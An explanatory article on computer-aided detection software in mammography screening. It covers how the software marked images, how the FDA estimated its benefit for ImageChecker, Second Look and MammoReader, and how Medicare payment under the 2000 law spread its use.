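# Computer-aided mammography from 1998 to 2026 and how to evaluate human-AI teams

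## How mammograms are read and what the software was meant to add

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks areas of a medical image for a radiologist to examine. Its best-known use is in mammography, the X-ray examination for breast cancer screening in women. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first CAD system for mammograms in 1998. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans, paid for its use, and most American clinics adopted it. Large studies of radiologists working with the software then found little or no benefit. Since 2021, researchers have tested newer systems, built on deep learning, in trials.

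That gives mammography one of the longer records of people and machines working together on an important decision. Interpreting the record takes some background, because the studies measured different things, and a system can do well on one measure while adding nothing on another.

### From the X-ray to the biopsy

Screening mammograms are for women without symptoms. A technologist presses each breast between two plates and takes low-dose X-rays from different angles, according to *Mammograms*, a National Cancer Institute guide for patients. An older fact sheet from the institute gives two X-rays of each breast as the usual number, so the radiologist normally reads four, plus earlier ones for comparison if the clinic has them.

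Cancer appears on a mammogram mainly as a mass or as a group of microcalcifications, which are white specks of calcium too small to feel. A mass with a smooth, round edge is often a harmless cyst, while one with a jagged outline calls for more tests. Neither sign is easy to pick out, because a mammogram shows the full thickness of the breast in one flat picture. Overlapping normal tissue can look like a lesion, and dense tissue can hide a real one.

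American radiologists record their assessments on the BI-RADS (Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System) scale. In the American College of Radiology's *Mammography Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), categories 1 (negative) and 2 (benign) both mean essentially no likelihood of cancer, and the woman returns to routine screening. Category 3 (probably benign) means a likelihood of up to 2%, and usually leads to a follow-up in six months. Category 4 covers likelihoods from 2% to 95%, and category 5 covers anything higher. Both call for a biopsy, in which a doctor removes tissue for a laboratory to examine. Category 6 is for cancers that a biopsy has already confirmed. Category 0 means that the radiologist cannot decide from these images and wants more.

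Category 0 matters most in screening, because a woman whose mammogram is given this category gets a letter asking her to come back, which is called a recall. The American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS v2025 Manual* (2025) defines a positive screening examination in much the same way, as one that leads to images beyond the standard set. So although the scale has several categories, at this stage it mostly records whether the woman is recalled.

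Most recalls are false alarms. Wolfe, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *What do experts look at and what do experts find*, put the American recall rate at about 10%, in a population where 0.3% to 0.5% of women have breast cancer. Extra images clear many of the recalled women, and some of the rest go on to biopsy. Nobody knows on the day of the reading which of the women who were not recalled have cancer. Researchers find out by waiting, often a year or more, and matching later diagnoses to the old mammograms.

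### One reader or two

In the United States one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, while most European programmes use two readers. In Britain, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, two trained readers each decide whether to recall the woman. If they disagree, the case goes to arbitration, and some centres also send every proposed recall there. In other programmes, the two readers discuss disagreements until they reach a consensus. European readers also tend to see more mammograms. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggest 3,500 to 11,000 a year for each reader, whereas the American minimum is 960 every two years, according to *Volume trumps experience when reading mammograms* on the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

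A second reader finds more cancers. In the evidence review the European Commission published in 2019, two readers found an estimated 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms, compared with 460 for one reader. Cancers diagnosed between screens fell from 220 to 172 per 100,000. Recalls rose from 6,030 to 6,512, although that difference could have been due to chance.

Adding a second reader need not increase recalls, depending on how disagreements are settled. AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening* gives figures from a programme in which the first reader alone would have recalled 4.76% of women and found cancer in 0.80%. With a second reader and arbitration, the programme recalled 4.08% and found cancer in 0.88%. If either reader could have recalled a woman without arbitration, the recall rate would have been 6.19%.

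*Screening-detected breast cancers*, an analysis of about a million double-read examinations, found that nearly a quarter of the cancers detected by screening (1,326 of 5,611) were caught by one trained reader and passed by the other, even though the two readers disagreed on only 5.3% of the examinations.

Most American clinics did not use double reading. The FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002) for Second Look, an early CAD system, credits double reading with increasing sensitivity (the share of cancers that readers catch) by 5% to 15%, but notes that it is "not commonly performed". Software that could do part of a second reader's job was therefore appealing.

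### Why radiologists miss cancers

Some cancers do not show on a mammogram, so neither readers nor marking software can find them there. But nearly half of missed breast cancers are visible on earlier images once somebody knows where to look, according to *Why we still miss breast cancers*, a 2026 review.

A radiologist can miss a visible cancer by failing to see it, or by seeing it and deciding it is not cancer. Eye tracking can roughly distinguish the two. Wolfe and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 17 radiologists as they searched 80 mammograms, 60 of them with masses. They classed a missed mass as a search error if the radiologist never looked at it, a recognition error if the radiologist looked at it for less than half a second, and a decision error if the radiologist looked at it for longer. Of the misses, 25% were search errors, 25% were recognition errors and 50% were decision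 errors. A 1996 eye-tracking study of mammography had found the same split, but its three experts missed only eight cancers.

These percentages are less certain than they appear. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single time limit may misclassify errors. People can also look at something without noticing it. Wolfe and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers hid a picture of a gorilla in a lung scan. The gorilla was about 48 times the size of the nodules the radiologists were looking for, yet 83% of the 24 radiologists did not report it, and most of those had looked at or near it.

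*Error and discrepancy in radiology* attributes 60% to 80% of errors across radiology as a whole to failures to notice an abnormality. Such failures might therefore explain a quarter of the misses or most of them, depending on the source and the counting method.

CAD software targeted only one of the two problems. The FDA approved Second Look to help radiologists in "minimizing observational oversights", and a mark can draw a radiologist's attention to a spot she overlooked. It is much less clear how a mark would help if she has already studied the spot and judged it harmless, particularly when she knows that most marks fall on healthy tissue.

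### How Second Look produced its marks

Mammograms were still sheets of film around 2000, so an operator first fed them into a scanner, which used a laser to turn them into digital images. According to the FDA summary, the software then ran two separate searches, one for each of the main forms of cancer.

The search for calcifications started with a filter that brightened small bright spots. The software separated each spot from its background by comparing it with the brightness nearby, and analysed its shape. It grouped spots of the kind that usually go with cancer, so that each lay within 3 millimetres of another. For groups of more than three spots, it checked how the spots were spread out and how bright they were, and kept the groups that met its requirements.

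To find masses, the software used a coarser copy of the image, with a resolution of 700 microns. A filter highlighted roughly round patches that were brighter than their surroundings, and the software compared their size and shape with reference values.

Both searches ran on one picture at a time. A final stage pooled the candidates from all of a woman's pictures, weighed each by its estimated likelihood of being cancer, and passed on the set most likely to contain a cancer. *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine* classes early CAD as rule-based software without machine learning. That description fits the filters and the 3-millimetre rule well, but it fits the final stage less well because, according to the FDA summary, that stage used classifiers, which sounds more like statistical pattern recognition.

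The radiologist received a printed sheet with small copies of the mammograms, on which rectangles marked suspicious clusters and ellipses marked suspicious masses. Radiologists were instructed to read the films as usual, decide whether the woman needed further tests, and only then pick up the printout and look again at the marked places on the original films. If there were no marks, the reading was over. According to the account of the FDA's rules in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, radiologists must not drop a finding because the software left it unmarked.

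If radiologists follow these instructions exactly, the software can add recalls but cannot cancel any. In principle, then, it cannot cause a missed cancer, and the FDA summary states this on the condition that radiologists use the system as labelled. Radiologists may, however, search less carefully when they know that a printout is coming. CAD also differs from double reading in how disagreements are resolved. A human second reader who disagrees can force an arbitration, whereas with CAD the radiologist who missed the cancer also decides whether to act on the mark.

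### The measures, on a thousand women

Imagine 1,000 women who come for screening, 5 of whom have breast cancer. A radiologist without software recalls 100 of them.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 4 | 96 | 100 |
| Not recalled | 1 | 899 | 900 |
| Total | 5 | 995 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist calls positive, here 4 of 5, or 80%. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist calls negative, here 899 of 995, or 90.4%. The recall rate is 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The positive predictive value is the share of recalled women who have cancer, here 4%. The cancer detection rate is 4 per 1,000 women screened. The percentage of correct verdicts is a poor measure because a radiologist who recalled no one would score 99.5%.

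A woman whose cancer the radiologist missed may find a lump herself months later. If she is diagnosed before her next screen is due, the cancer is called an interval cancer. The longer researchers wait for such cases, the more missed cancers they find and the lower the measured sensitivity. The studies of interval cancers in the European Commission review used follow-up periods of 12, 18 and 24 months, which is one reason to be wary of comparing sensitivities between countries.

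Suppose one of the four detected cancers is ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, which may or may not become invasive cancer. American audits count DCIS as cancer, so the detection rate stays at 4 per 1,000, but only three of the four women have an invasive tumour. Doctors have begun to consider monitoring some low-risk cases instead of operating, although Minichetti, Cereser and colleagues (2026), in *BI-RADS v2025*, note that there is still too little long-term evidence. Microcalcifications can be a sign of DCIS, so a program that looks for them may well find more of it.

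Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how readily the reader recalls patients. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Radiologists’ Performance at Reduced Recall Rates in Mammography*, readers who could recall as many cases as they liked had a median sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.81. With recalls capped at 10% of cases, sensitivity dropped to 0.55 and specificity rose to 0.95.

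The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is an attempt to avoid this problem. It is the chance that a reader rates a randomly chosen cancer case as more suspicious than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* gives Dutch screening radiologists an AUC of 0.91. A reader that good would correctly rank about 4,527 of the 5 × 995 = 4,975 such pairs in the imagined group. In principle the AUC does not depend on where the reader sets the threshold for recall, but in practice it can, and it fell from 0.84 to 0.75 in the experiment with capped recalls.

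Suppose the same thousand women are screened with CAD, and its marks lead to 21 extra recalls. If one of the 21 is the woman with the missed cancer, sensitivity rises to 100%, specificity falls to 88.3%, and the positive predictive value barely changes, at 4.1%. The software has found one more cancer and caused 20 more false alarms. If all 21 are healthy, a difference of one woman in a thousand, sensitivity stays at 80%, specificity is 88.2%, and the positive predictive value falls to 3.3%. In that case the software has frightened 21 healthy women and found no additional cancer.

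### Four things a study can measure

The easiest thing to measure is the accuracy of the software alone. Researchers run it on mammograms from women with known cancers and count how often it marks the right spot. Second Look scored 85% on this sort of test. But standalone accuracy doesn't show whether the software would help a radiologist. If it marked four of the five cancers in the imagined group, its accuracy would be the same whether or not those four included the one she missed. It could help her find that cancer only if it marked it and she believed the mark.

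To measure joint performance, meaning the results of the reader and the software together, researchers need radiologists to read the images. In a reader study, many radiologists read the same selected cases with and without the software. The set is enriched, with a far higher share of cancers than real screening has, because otherwise each reader would need to read thousands of normal mammograms to see a handful of cancers. The comparison is well controlled, but the conditions differ from real screening. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* mentions visual search experiments in which people missed more targets when targets were rare, and cancers are not rare in a reader study. Readers also know that no patient is waiting for the result. In the capped-recall experiment, they recalled a median of 25% of cases before the cap, while the Australian screening programme recommends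 10% for a first screen.

Studying radiologists and the software in a working clinic avoids the artificial conditions of a laboratory study, but there are few cancers to study. Among 10,000 women there might be 50 cancers, and a radiologist with 80% sensitivity misses 10. The software can improve detection only among those 10, and some of them will not be visible. Researchers can have each radiologist record one verdict before seeing the software's marks and another afterwards. This keeps the women and the reader the same, but it assumes that the first verdict is as careful as it would have been without the software. Researchers can also compare clinics or periods with and without CAD, but then they have to account for other differences between them. Recalls and detected cancers can be counted fairly soon, but sensitivity cannot be calculated until the interval cancers are known.

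None of this shows what happens to the women, which is the point of screening. The National Cancer Institute's *Breast Cancer Screening (PDQ®)* reports evidence that mammography lowers breast cancer deaths in women aged 50 to 69, and that it also detects some cancers that would never have become life-threatening. *Economic evaluation of artificial intelligence for cancer detection* cites an estimate that taking part in an organised programme cuts breast cancer deaths by 20% to 30%. Software that helps a radiologist find a few more cancers could change that figure only slightly, and a trial would have to be enormous to detect the change. Even for double reading, the European Commission review found no estimate of the effect on deaths. It is more practical to count interval cancers, which turn up between screens. Their number should fall if the software catches dangerous tumours early, but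 not if it only finds more DCIS that would never have grown, even though that would raise the detection rate.

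## The approvals of 1998 to 2002: estimating benefit from the computer's marks

For a company that wanted to sell CAD in the late 1990s, the obvious experiment was to have radiologists screen women with and without the software and count the cancers they found. But cancer is so rare in screening that the experiment would have needed a huge number of women.

The companies instead started with women recently diagnosed with breast cancer, found each woman's previous mammogram, which a radiologist had read as normal, and ran the software on it. If the software marked the spot where the cancer later appeared, a radiologist using it might have found the cancer a year or two earlier. The companies then had to estimate how many of these marks a radiologist would have acted on.

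R2 Technology, a Californian company that was developing CAD research from the University of Chicago, was the first to win approval. It applied in December 1997, and the FDA approved its ImageChecker M1000 on June 26, 1998, according to the agency's database entry, *Premarket Approval (PMA)*. Clinica's *FDA panel recommends approval for computer-assisted mammography screening device* reported that a panel of outside advisers had unanimously backed the device, with conditions on its labelling.

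### ImageChecker and 427 earlier mammograms

*Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography* (Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues, 2000), the main study of ImageChecker, was published two years after the approval. It covered 1,083 cancers detected by screening, drawn from nearly 300,000 mammograms at 13 centres, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000). For 427 of the cancers, it also included the woman's previous mammogram.

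Radiologists who knew where to look could see something on 286 of the 427 earlier mammograms. Panels of radiologists read these films without knowing what had happened to the women. Based on an index of the panels' verdicts, 115 of the cancers warranted a recall, and ImageChecker marked 89 of them, or 77%. Warren Burhenne and colleagues concluded that the software could have cut the number of missed cancers by 77%. For that to happen, the radiologists who originally missed these cancers would have had to act on all 89 correct marks.

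The study also included radiologists who were using the software, but only to measure recalls. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women before their clinics installed ImageChecker and 7.6% afterwards, a difference that could have been due to chance. This is weak evidence that the software does not increase recalls. Radiologists who follow the instructions can only add recalls after seeing the marks, so the software should not have caused the drop. Whatever did, perhaps a different mix of women or chance, could just as easily have hidden a small increase due to the software.

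When the FDA (1998) approved ImageChecker, it told the public that the device had improved radiologists' detection from about 80 in 100 cancers to almost 88. The improved figure may well be a calculation rather than a measurement of radiologists at work. In the same notice, the agency estimated that radiologists miss 20 cancers for every 80 they find, and that about half of those 20 are overlooked. If the software marks 77% of the ten overlooked cancers and the radiologist acts on every mark, the total rises from 80 to 87.7. This reconstruction is a guess, though it fits the FDA's figure well.

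### The Second Look calculation

CADx Medical Systems used the same general method for Second Look, which the FDA approved on January 31, 2002. The FDA summary gives enough numbers to redo the calculation.

The software's standalone score of 85% came from 930 mammograms that had led to a cancer diagnosis. Radiologists had found all 930 cancers without the software, which marked 791 of them. To test whether the marks were repeatable, CADx ran 25 of the cases ten times on each of three machines, and the software marked the cancer in 745 of the 750 runs.

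CADx used earlier mammograms to estimate how many more cancers radiologists might find with the computer's marks. Seventeen institutions supplied 402 cases in which a radiologist had read a mammogram as normal or benign, but a screen within the next 24 months had led to a cancer diagnosis. Both sets of films were available for 377 cases. Three radiologists read the earlier films separately, without knowing the outcome. At least one of them wanted further tests in 313 cases.

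Two other radiologists, who could see the later films, then checked whether the panel had picked the right spot. At least one panelist had picked it in 177 cases. In the other 136, the panel had wanted tests only for places that did not match the cancer.

Second Look marked 111 of these 177 cancers (62.7%), compared with 85% of the cancers that radiologists had found themselves. The lower rate isn't surprising, since a cancer that one radiologist has missed is likely to be harder to see.

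CADx next estimated how a radiologist would respond to the 111 correct marks. It had not shown the marks to the panel, so it used the panel's unaided verdicts instead. A marked cancer counted as 1 if all three panelists had wanted tests at that spot, as 2/3 if two had, and as 1/3 if only one had. The total was 80.3, so CADx in effect assumed that radiologists would act on 72% of the correct marks.

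Finally, CADx needed to decide how many missed cancers there were. With hindsight, the two checking radiologists could see a lesion in 242 of the 313 cases. They had not examined the 64 cases in which no panelist wanted tests, so the company assumed that all 64 had a visible lesion too. That made 306 missed cancers, and 80.3 divided by 306 is 26.2%. The FDA concluded that Second Look reduced missed cancers by "at least 26.2%", with a 95% confidence interval from 21.9% to 30.7%.

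The confidence interval accounts for chance in which cancers were sampled, but not for the possibility that radiologists respond to marks differently from how CADx assumed.

### What counts as a missed cancer

The same 80.3 cancers can give very different percentages, depending on the denominator.

| Denominator | Number of cancers | 80.3 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that at least one panelist would have worked up | 177 | 45% |
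| Cancers that the checking radiologists could see in hindsight | 242 | 33% |
| The same, plus the 64 cases they did not examine | 306 | 26% |
| All cancers with an earlier mammogram available | 377 | 21% |

To its credit, CADx did not use a denominator that would have made its software look better. The last row is still the easiest to interpret, because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about what was visible. It gives the share of these later cancers that the software might have helped a radiologist find at the previous screen.

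Brem, Baum and colleagues (2003), in *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection*, reported that CAD increased radiologists' sensitivity by 21.2%. This is the same study that the FDA's figure came from, so it isn't independent support for that figure. Both reports have the same number of institutions, the same 377 earlier mammograms, the same 313 that the panel wanted to work up and the same 177 cancers in the right place.

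They counted the 377 cancers as detected by radiologists and added another 123 as missed, which gave a sensitivity of 377/500, or 75.4%. They then credited the software with 80 of the 123, which raised sensitivity to 457/500, or 91.4%. The relative increase is 21.2%. Because both rates are out of 500, this is the same as 80/377, the last row of the table.

The figure of 123 appears to be the weighted total for all 177 cancers, whether or not the software marked them. If so, it is the number that an average panelist would have caught without any software. The reasoning that credits Second Look with 80 cancers would therefore credit a second radiologist with 123. Edward Sickles, a co-author of the ImageChecker study, had made a similar comparison in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998), where he called ImageChecker "measurably better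 than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist".

Brem and colleagues also projected that for every 100,000 women whose cancers radiologists find without CAD, the software would find cancer in another 21,200. This is misleading if it suggests a permanent increase, because radiologists found all 377 cancers in the study one screen later. A cancer that a clinic finds a year early will not be in the next year's count. After the clinic has used the software for a while, its yearly count should return to roughly the old level, apart from cancers that would otherwise have caused symptoms between screens or never have come to light.

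The Second Look sample included no interval cancers, the ones that better screening would most need to prevent, because every cancer in it was detected on a later screening mammogram.

### What radiologists would do with a correct mark

For the same software accuracy, the result also depends on how often radiologists are assumed to act on correct marks. If they acted on all 111, the reduction in missed cancers would be 111/306, or 36%. If they acted half as often as CADx assumed, it would be 13%. If they acted on one correct mark in ten, it would be under 4%.

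The FDA regarded the company's assumption as the worst case. A panelist who failed to flag a cancer might have overlooked it or misjudged it, and a mark would mainly help with an oversight. CADx had not recorded which of these had happened, so it assumed that every failure was a misjudgement, the less favourable possibility.

That would make 80.3 a minimum if radiologists in a clinic were as willing to act on a marked spot as the panelists were to act on one they found themselves. There are several reasons to doubt this.

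One is that a radiologist had already cleared the mammogram in every one of these cases, and in some of them had probably seen the lesion and decided it was benign. The FDA estimated in 1998 that about half of missed cancers are seen but judged benign. If that was true of half the cancers credited to Second Look, and a mark would not have changed the radiologist's mind about any of them, the reduction falls from 26% to 13%.

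The panel also seems to have been very willing to order tests. At least one of the three panelists wanted a work-up in 83% of the cases, and often in the wrong place. In CADx's other study, ten experienced radiologists in ordinary screening wanted further tests for 16.6% of women. The gap is large, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because three readers will flag more cases than one and all the women in the first study later turned out to have cancer. If panelists flag almost anything doubtful, the weights based on their verdicts will exaggerate how often a radiologist in a clinic would act.

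MammoReader, a rival system, made 1,099 marks on 300 consecutive screening examinations, according to the FDA summary reproduced in Innolitics' *Second Look*. That is about 3.7 marks per woman, and presumably nearly all of them were false. At that rate, the thousand women imagined earlier would receive some 3,700 marks, and one of the women would have a cancer the radiologist had missed. The radiologist would have to take the mark on her cancer seriously after dismissing thousands of others, which the panelists were never asked to do.

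*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* later tested the benefit with actual readers. Nineteen radiologists read 120 mammograms from earlier negative screens, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. They identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without CAD and 42.1% with it. The increase of 58 readings equals about 15% of the 399 in which radiologists missed the cancer without CAD.

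So the marks did help, at least in a test where a quarter of the women had cancer. They also raised recalls among the other women from 16.9% to 23.9%, and all 19 radiologists recalled more. In real screening, where healthy women outnumber missed cancers by about a thousand to one, a rise of seven percentage points in false alarms would be a major drawback.

### MammoReader's 75 of 327

The FDA approved MammoReader, made by Intelligent Systems Software of Florida, on January 15, 2002, about two weeks before Second Look. (The agency's database now lists both under the name Second Look and the company iCAD, which makes them easy to confuse.)

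Its makers estimated the radiologist's response differently. Three radiologists reviewed each of 327 cancers using the current films, the earlier films and the reports. They judged whether the lesion was visible on the earlier mammogram and, if so, whether it would warrant a recall in ordinary screening if something drew their attention to it.

This is closer to the right question than CADx's, because a mark draws attention to a spot. But the radiologists knew the spots had become cancers, and it's hard to say honestly that you would have ignored a faint shadow when you know what it became. The FDA acknowledged this and warned that the resulting percentage "may be overestimated".

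| Radiologists who would recall | Cancers | Marked by MammoReader | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 53 | 39 | 1 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 | 41 | 2/3 |
| 1 of 3 | 56 | 26 | 1/3 |
| Weighted total | 109 | 75 | |

According to the FDA summary, radiologists could have found cancer an average of 14 months sooner in 23% (75 divided by 327) of the women with an earlier screening mammogram. The comparable figure for Second Look is the 21% in the last row of its table, not the 26% in the FDA's conclusion.

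MammoReader marked 74% of the cancers that all three radiologists would have recalled, but only 46% of those that just one would have recalled. A second human reader would be most likely to catch the cancers in the first group, though MammoReader's makers could reasonably argue that a mark is also most useful on a cancer that radiologists will agree is suspicious.

The weighted totals of the radiologists' judgements were 109 of 327 for MammoReader and 123 of 377 for Second Look. Both come to 33%, even though only MammoReader's radiologists knew where the cancer was. Perhaps hindsight inflated MammoReader's figure and the panel's readiness to order tests inflated Second Look's. Whatever the reason, the agreement is little reassurance about the software, because neither company measured how radiologists respond to marks in practice.

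### The studies with radiologists using the software

Both companies did study radiologists working with the marks, but to find out about false alarms.

For Second Look, ten radiologists at five institutions read 3,946 consecutive screening mammograms. Each recorded a decision, looked at the printout and decided again. They wanted further tests for 657 women before seeing the marks and for 20 more afterwards, so the rate rose from 16.6% to 17.2%. The FDA called the increase "statistically and clinically insignificant", partly because the confidence intervals of the two rates overlapped.

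Checking whether the intervals overlap is the wrong test for this design, because the same radiologists judged the same women twice, before and after seeing the computer's marks. It might be a rough guide if the two rates came from separate groups of women. The marks led to 20 additional work-ups, which is a small increase, but there is little reason to attribute it to chance.

Whether it was clinically insignificant depends on how many of the 20 women had cancer, and the FDA summary doesn't include that number. The number would have been a useful check on the company's estimate. If the radiologists found 4 cancers per 1,000 women by themselves, they found about 16 in this group. For the computer to add 21%, three or four of the 20 women would need to have had cancer, or roughly one in six, compared with only about one in 40 of the women the radiologists had already chosen for tests. It would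 be remarkable if the spots that radiologists had first passed over were so much more likely to be cancer than the ones they had picked out themselves.

According to their past records, the radiologists had wanted further tests for 13.3% of women in the months before the study. During the study, the rate was 16.6% even before they saw any marks. The FDA took the difference as a sign of how much these rates vary anyway, which made an increase of half a point seem trivial. But it could also mean that taking part in the study changed how the radiologists read. If so, their first readings are a poor guide to what they would have done without the software.

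MammoReader's makers used a stronger design. Ten radiologists each read the same 300 examinations, a random half with the software and the other half without it. They did not know whether they would have the software for a case until they had finished their normal review of it. They recalled 18.1% of cases with the software and 15.1% without it, a relative increase of 20% (confidence interval about 7% to 33%). The effect varied a lot between radiologists. One recalled 29 of 150 cases without the software and 45 of 150 with it, while three others recalled fewer with it.

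The radiologists could also write notes, and four of them recorded nine cases that they recalled only because of the software. That is 0.6% of the 1,500 aided readings, close to the 0.5% in the Second Look study. Yet the comparison between aided and unaided readings showed an increase five times as large. Chance could explain some of the gap, and so could radiologists not writing notes. Still, the gap suggests that counting the decisions radiologists openly change after seeing the marks may understate the software's effect.

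Neither study could have measured how many more cancers radiologists find with the software. The 300 women in MammoReader's study probably included one or two with cancer. The companies therefore measured the software's drawbacks with real readers and estimated its benefit separately, and the FDA weighed one against the other. For MammoReader, it judged the extra recalls "acceptable considering the improvement in earlier detection", although no radiologist had yet achieved that improvement with the software.

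The Second Look study also could not have tested the FDA's assumption that correct use would not increase missed cancers. If radiologists searched less carefully because they expected a printout, their first readings would already have been worse, and comparing those with their second readings would not have shown it. Later experiments gave reasons to doubt the assumption.

### The claims on the label

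The advertised benefit of ImageChecker rose between 1998 and 2001. The FDA's 1998 announcement implied about 10 extra cancers for every 100 that radiologists were already finding. When the agency approved version 2.2 of the software, executives at its maker, R2 Technology, put the figure at 14.2 per 100, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *New version R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA*. By March 2001 R2 was claiming up to 20.5 per 100, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001).

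An FDA record reproduced in beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image* gives yet another figure, from the label for version 2.2, which said that ImageChecker could lead to the early detection of an additional 30,500 cancers for every 100,000 found by screening. In February 2002, the FDA approved a new label, which said that the software could result in earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers found by screening in women who had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months earlier.

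This may have been a large retreat. However, R2's claim from the previous year matches the old label almost word for word but gives 20,500 instead of 30,500, so one of the two numbers could be a typing error. If the label really said 20,500, the new percentage was slightly higher than the old one.

The new wording was more careful either way. It described the benefit as earlier detection rather than detection of additional cancers, and it applied only to women with a recent earlier mammogram, the only women included in the ImageChecker study. The 23.4% figure also appears to come from that study, because it is 100/427 and the label's confidence interval, 19.4% to 27.4%, matches a sample of 427.

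By October 2002 the FDA had approved another claim for ImageChecker, that it reduced missed cancers by at least 33.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002). The claim's wording closely resembles the FDA's conclusion about Second Look. The 33.6% is a share of missed cancers and the 23.4% is a share of all later cancers, so they don't contradict each other. A hospital comparing brochures could easily have thought ImageChecker's 33.6% beat MammoReader's 23%, though the two numbers measured different things.

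These estimates stayed in use for years. Hologic's *Understanding R2 ImageChecker 9.1* (2008), the manual for a later version that worked on digital mammograms, still quoted the 23.4%, though it explained that the number came from retrospective studies of the film-based software.

### Did the FDA approve CAD on standalone accuracy?

The FDA had data from radiologists using each of the three systems, and these data were about recalls. The companies also tested their systems on mammograms that radiologists had wrongly passed as normal, which is a harder and more relevant test than counting how many known cancers the software could mark.

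The evidence that radiologists would find more cancers combined the software's standalone accuracy on the earlier mammograms with other radiologists' opinions about which cancers warranted recalling the patient. None of the three companies reported how many additional cancers radiologists found in screening because of the software's marks.

The FDA reviewed this kind of evidence with its panel of outside advisers only once, for ImageChecker. It did not send MammoReader or Second Look to the panel because their applications largely duplicated information the panel had already seen. By 2008 the method was standard enough that the agency called it the "Burhenne study design", according to AuntMinnie's *CAD vendors hope FDA hearings will clear approval bottleneck* (2008). At those hearings, the FDA asked its advisers what other designs it should accept. Its current rules require manufacturers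 to show that the software improves readers' performance.

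## Medicare payment and the spread of the software in the United States

FDA approval allowed companies to sell CAD but did not require anyone to pay for it. In June 2001, three years after the approval of ImageChecker, clinics had installed only about 200 devices at 150 sites, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 sticks to high road in marketing CAD device* (2001). Medicare had started paying extra for the software just two months earlier, because Congress required it to.

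### Fifteen dollars a mammogram

In the autumn of 2000, both houses of Congress were considering bills to raise Medicare's payments for digital mammography, which records X-rays with a detector instead of film. Diagnostic Imaging reported that the bills were supported by Fischer Imaging, which was developing a digital machine, and the Susan G. Komen Breast Cancer Foundation, a patient advocacy group. Fischer's chief executive said GE Medical Systems also backed them, but GE would not confirm this. The American College of Radiology opposed the bills, telling the House that passing them could suggest that "corporate interests, rather than scientific study" decided what was medically appropriate.

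The dispute was mostly about digital machines, but the law Congress passed in December 2000 also covered CAD. Section 104 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Medicare, Medicaid, and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000* added $15 to the limit on Medicare's payment for a screening mammogram if the clinic converted the film to a digital image and ran software on it "to identify possible problem areas". The $15 applied from April to December 2001, after which Medicare officials were to decide whether the technology needed its own billing code. Congress passed the measure in the final hours of its session as part of a larger spending bill, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*.

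Section 104 did not require evidence that the software helped patients. It defined a new technology by three features: a significant change in the resources a test uses, a significant improvement in the test's performance, and a significant medical advance that should improve treatment. The wording leaves it unclear whether a technology needed all three. If one was enough, a machine could qualify because it cost more to run, even if it did not improve the test. The definition hardly mattered for CAD, since Congress had already described the software and set its price.

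Medicare was starting to ask much more of other new technologies. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Mammography and Beyond* (2001) describes criteria that the agency running Medicare had proposed in 2000. Officials would first ask whether evidence showed a medical benefit for a defined group of patients, then whether the service was substantially better than anything Medicare already covered. The Blue Cross and Blue Shield Association, whose assessments many private insurers used, also wanted evidence that patients would benefit outside a research setting.

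CAD would have struggled to meet these standards in December 2000, when the evidence for it consisted of estimates from old mammograms. In September 2001, five months after the payments began, *Radiology* published a study of radiologists using the software's marks when reading mammograms from nearly 13,000 women. An ordinary review might still have approved CAD, because the new criteria were only proposals and Medicare's local contractors made most coverage decisions. But somebody would probably have asked whether radiologists found more cancers with the software.

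### Who received the money

Clinics could receive less than the full $15. The Health Care Financing Administration's *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001) required contractors to pay the lowest of the clinic's actual charge, the local rate for a diagnostic mammogram of both breasts, and $84.23 (the usual limit of $69.23 plus the $15). AuntMinnie put the average diagnostic rate at about $81, so the software would have brought in about $12 in an average area.

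CAD had its own billing code from January 2002, which clinics could use only in addition to the code for the mammogram itself. The code covered the computer analysis and a further review by a physician, according to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services' *Medicare Carriers Manual* (2001). AuntMinnie reported the 2002 rate and, in *U.S. increases CAD reimbursement* (2003), the rate from March 2003. The 2001 split in the table assumes that contractors divided the $15 in the same proportions as the rest of the payment, as the instructions required.

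| Year | Extra payment for CAD | Technical part (equipment and staff) | Radiologist's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | up to $15.00 | $10.20 | $4.80 |
| 2002 | $17.74 | $14.48 | $3.26 |
| 2003 | $19.13 | $15.82 | $3.31 |

The total payment rose while the part for the radiologist's work fell. Users told AuntMinnie in 2002 that the marks added 7 to 18 seconds to a reading. At MammoReader's rate of 3.7 marks per woman, that is two to five seconds per mark, which is little time to reconsider a spot on a mammogram. The fee was the same whether the radiologist studied the marks or glanced at them, and whether or not they led her to a cancer.

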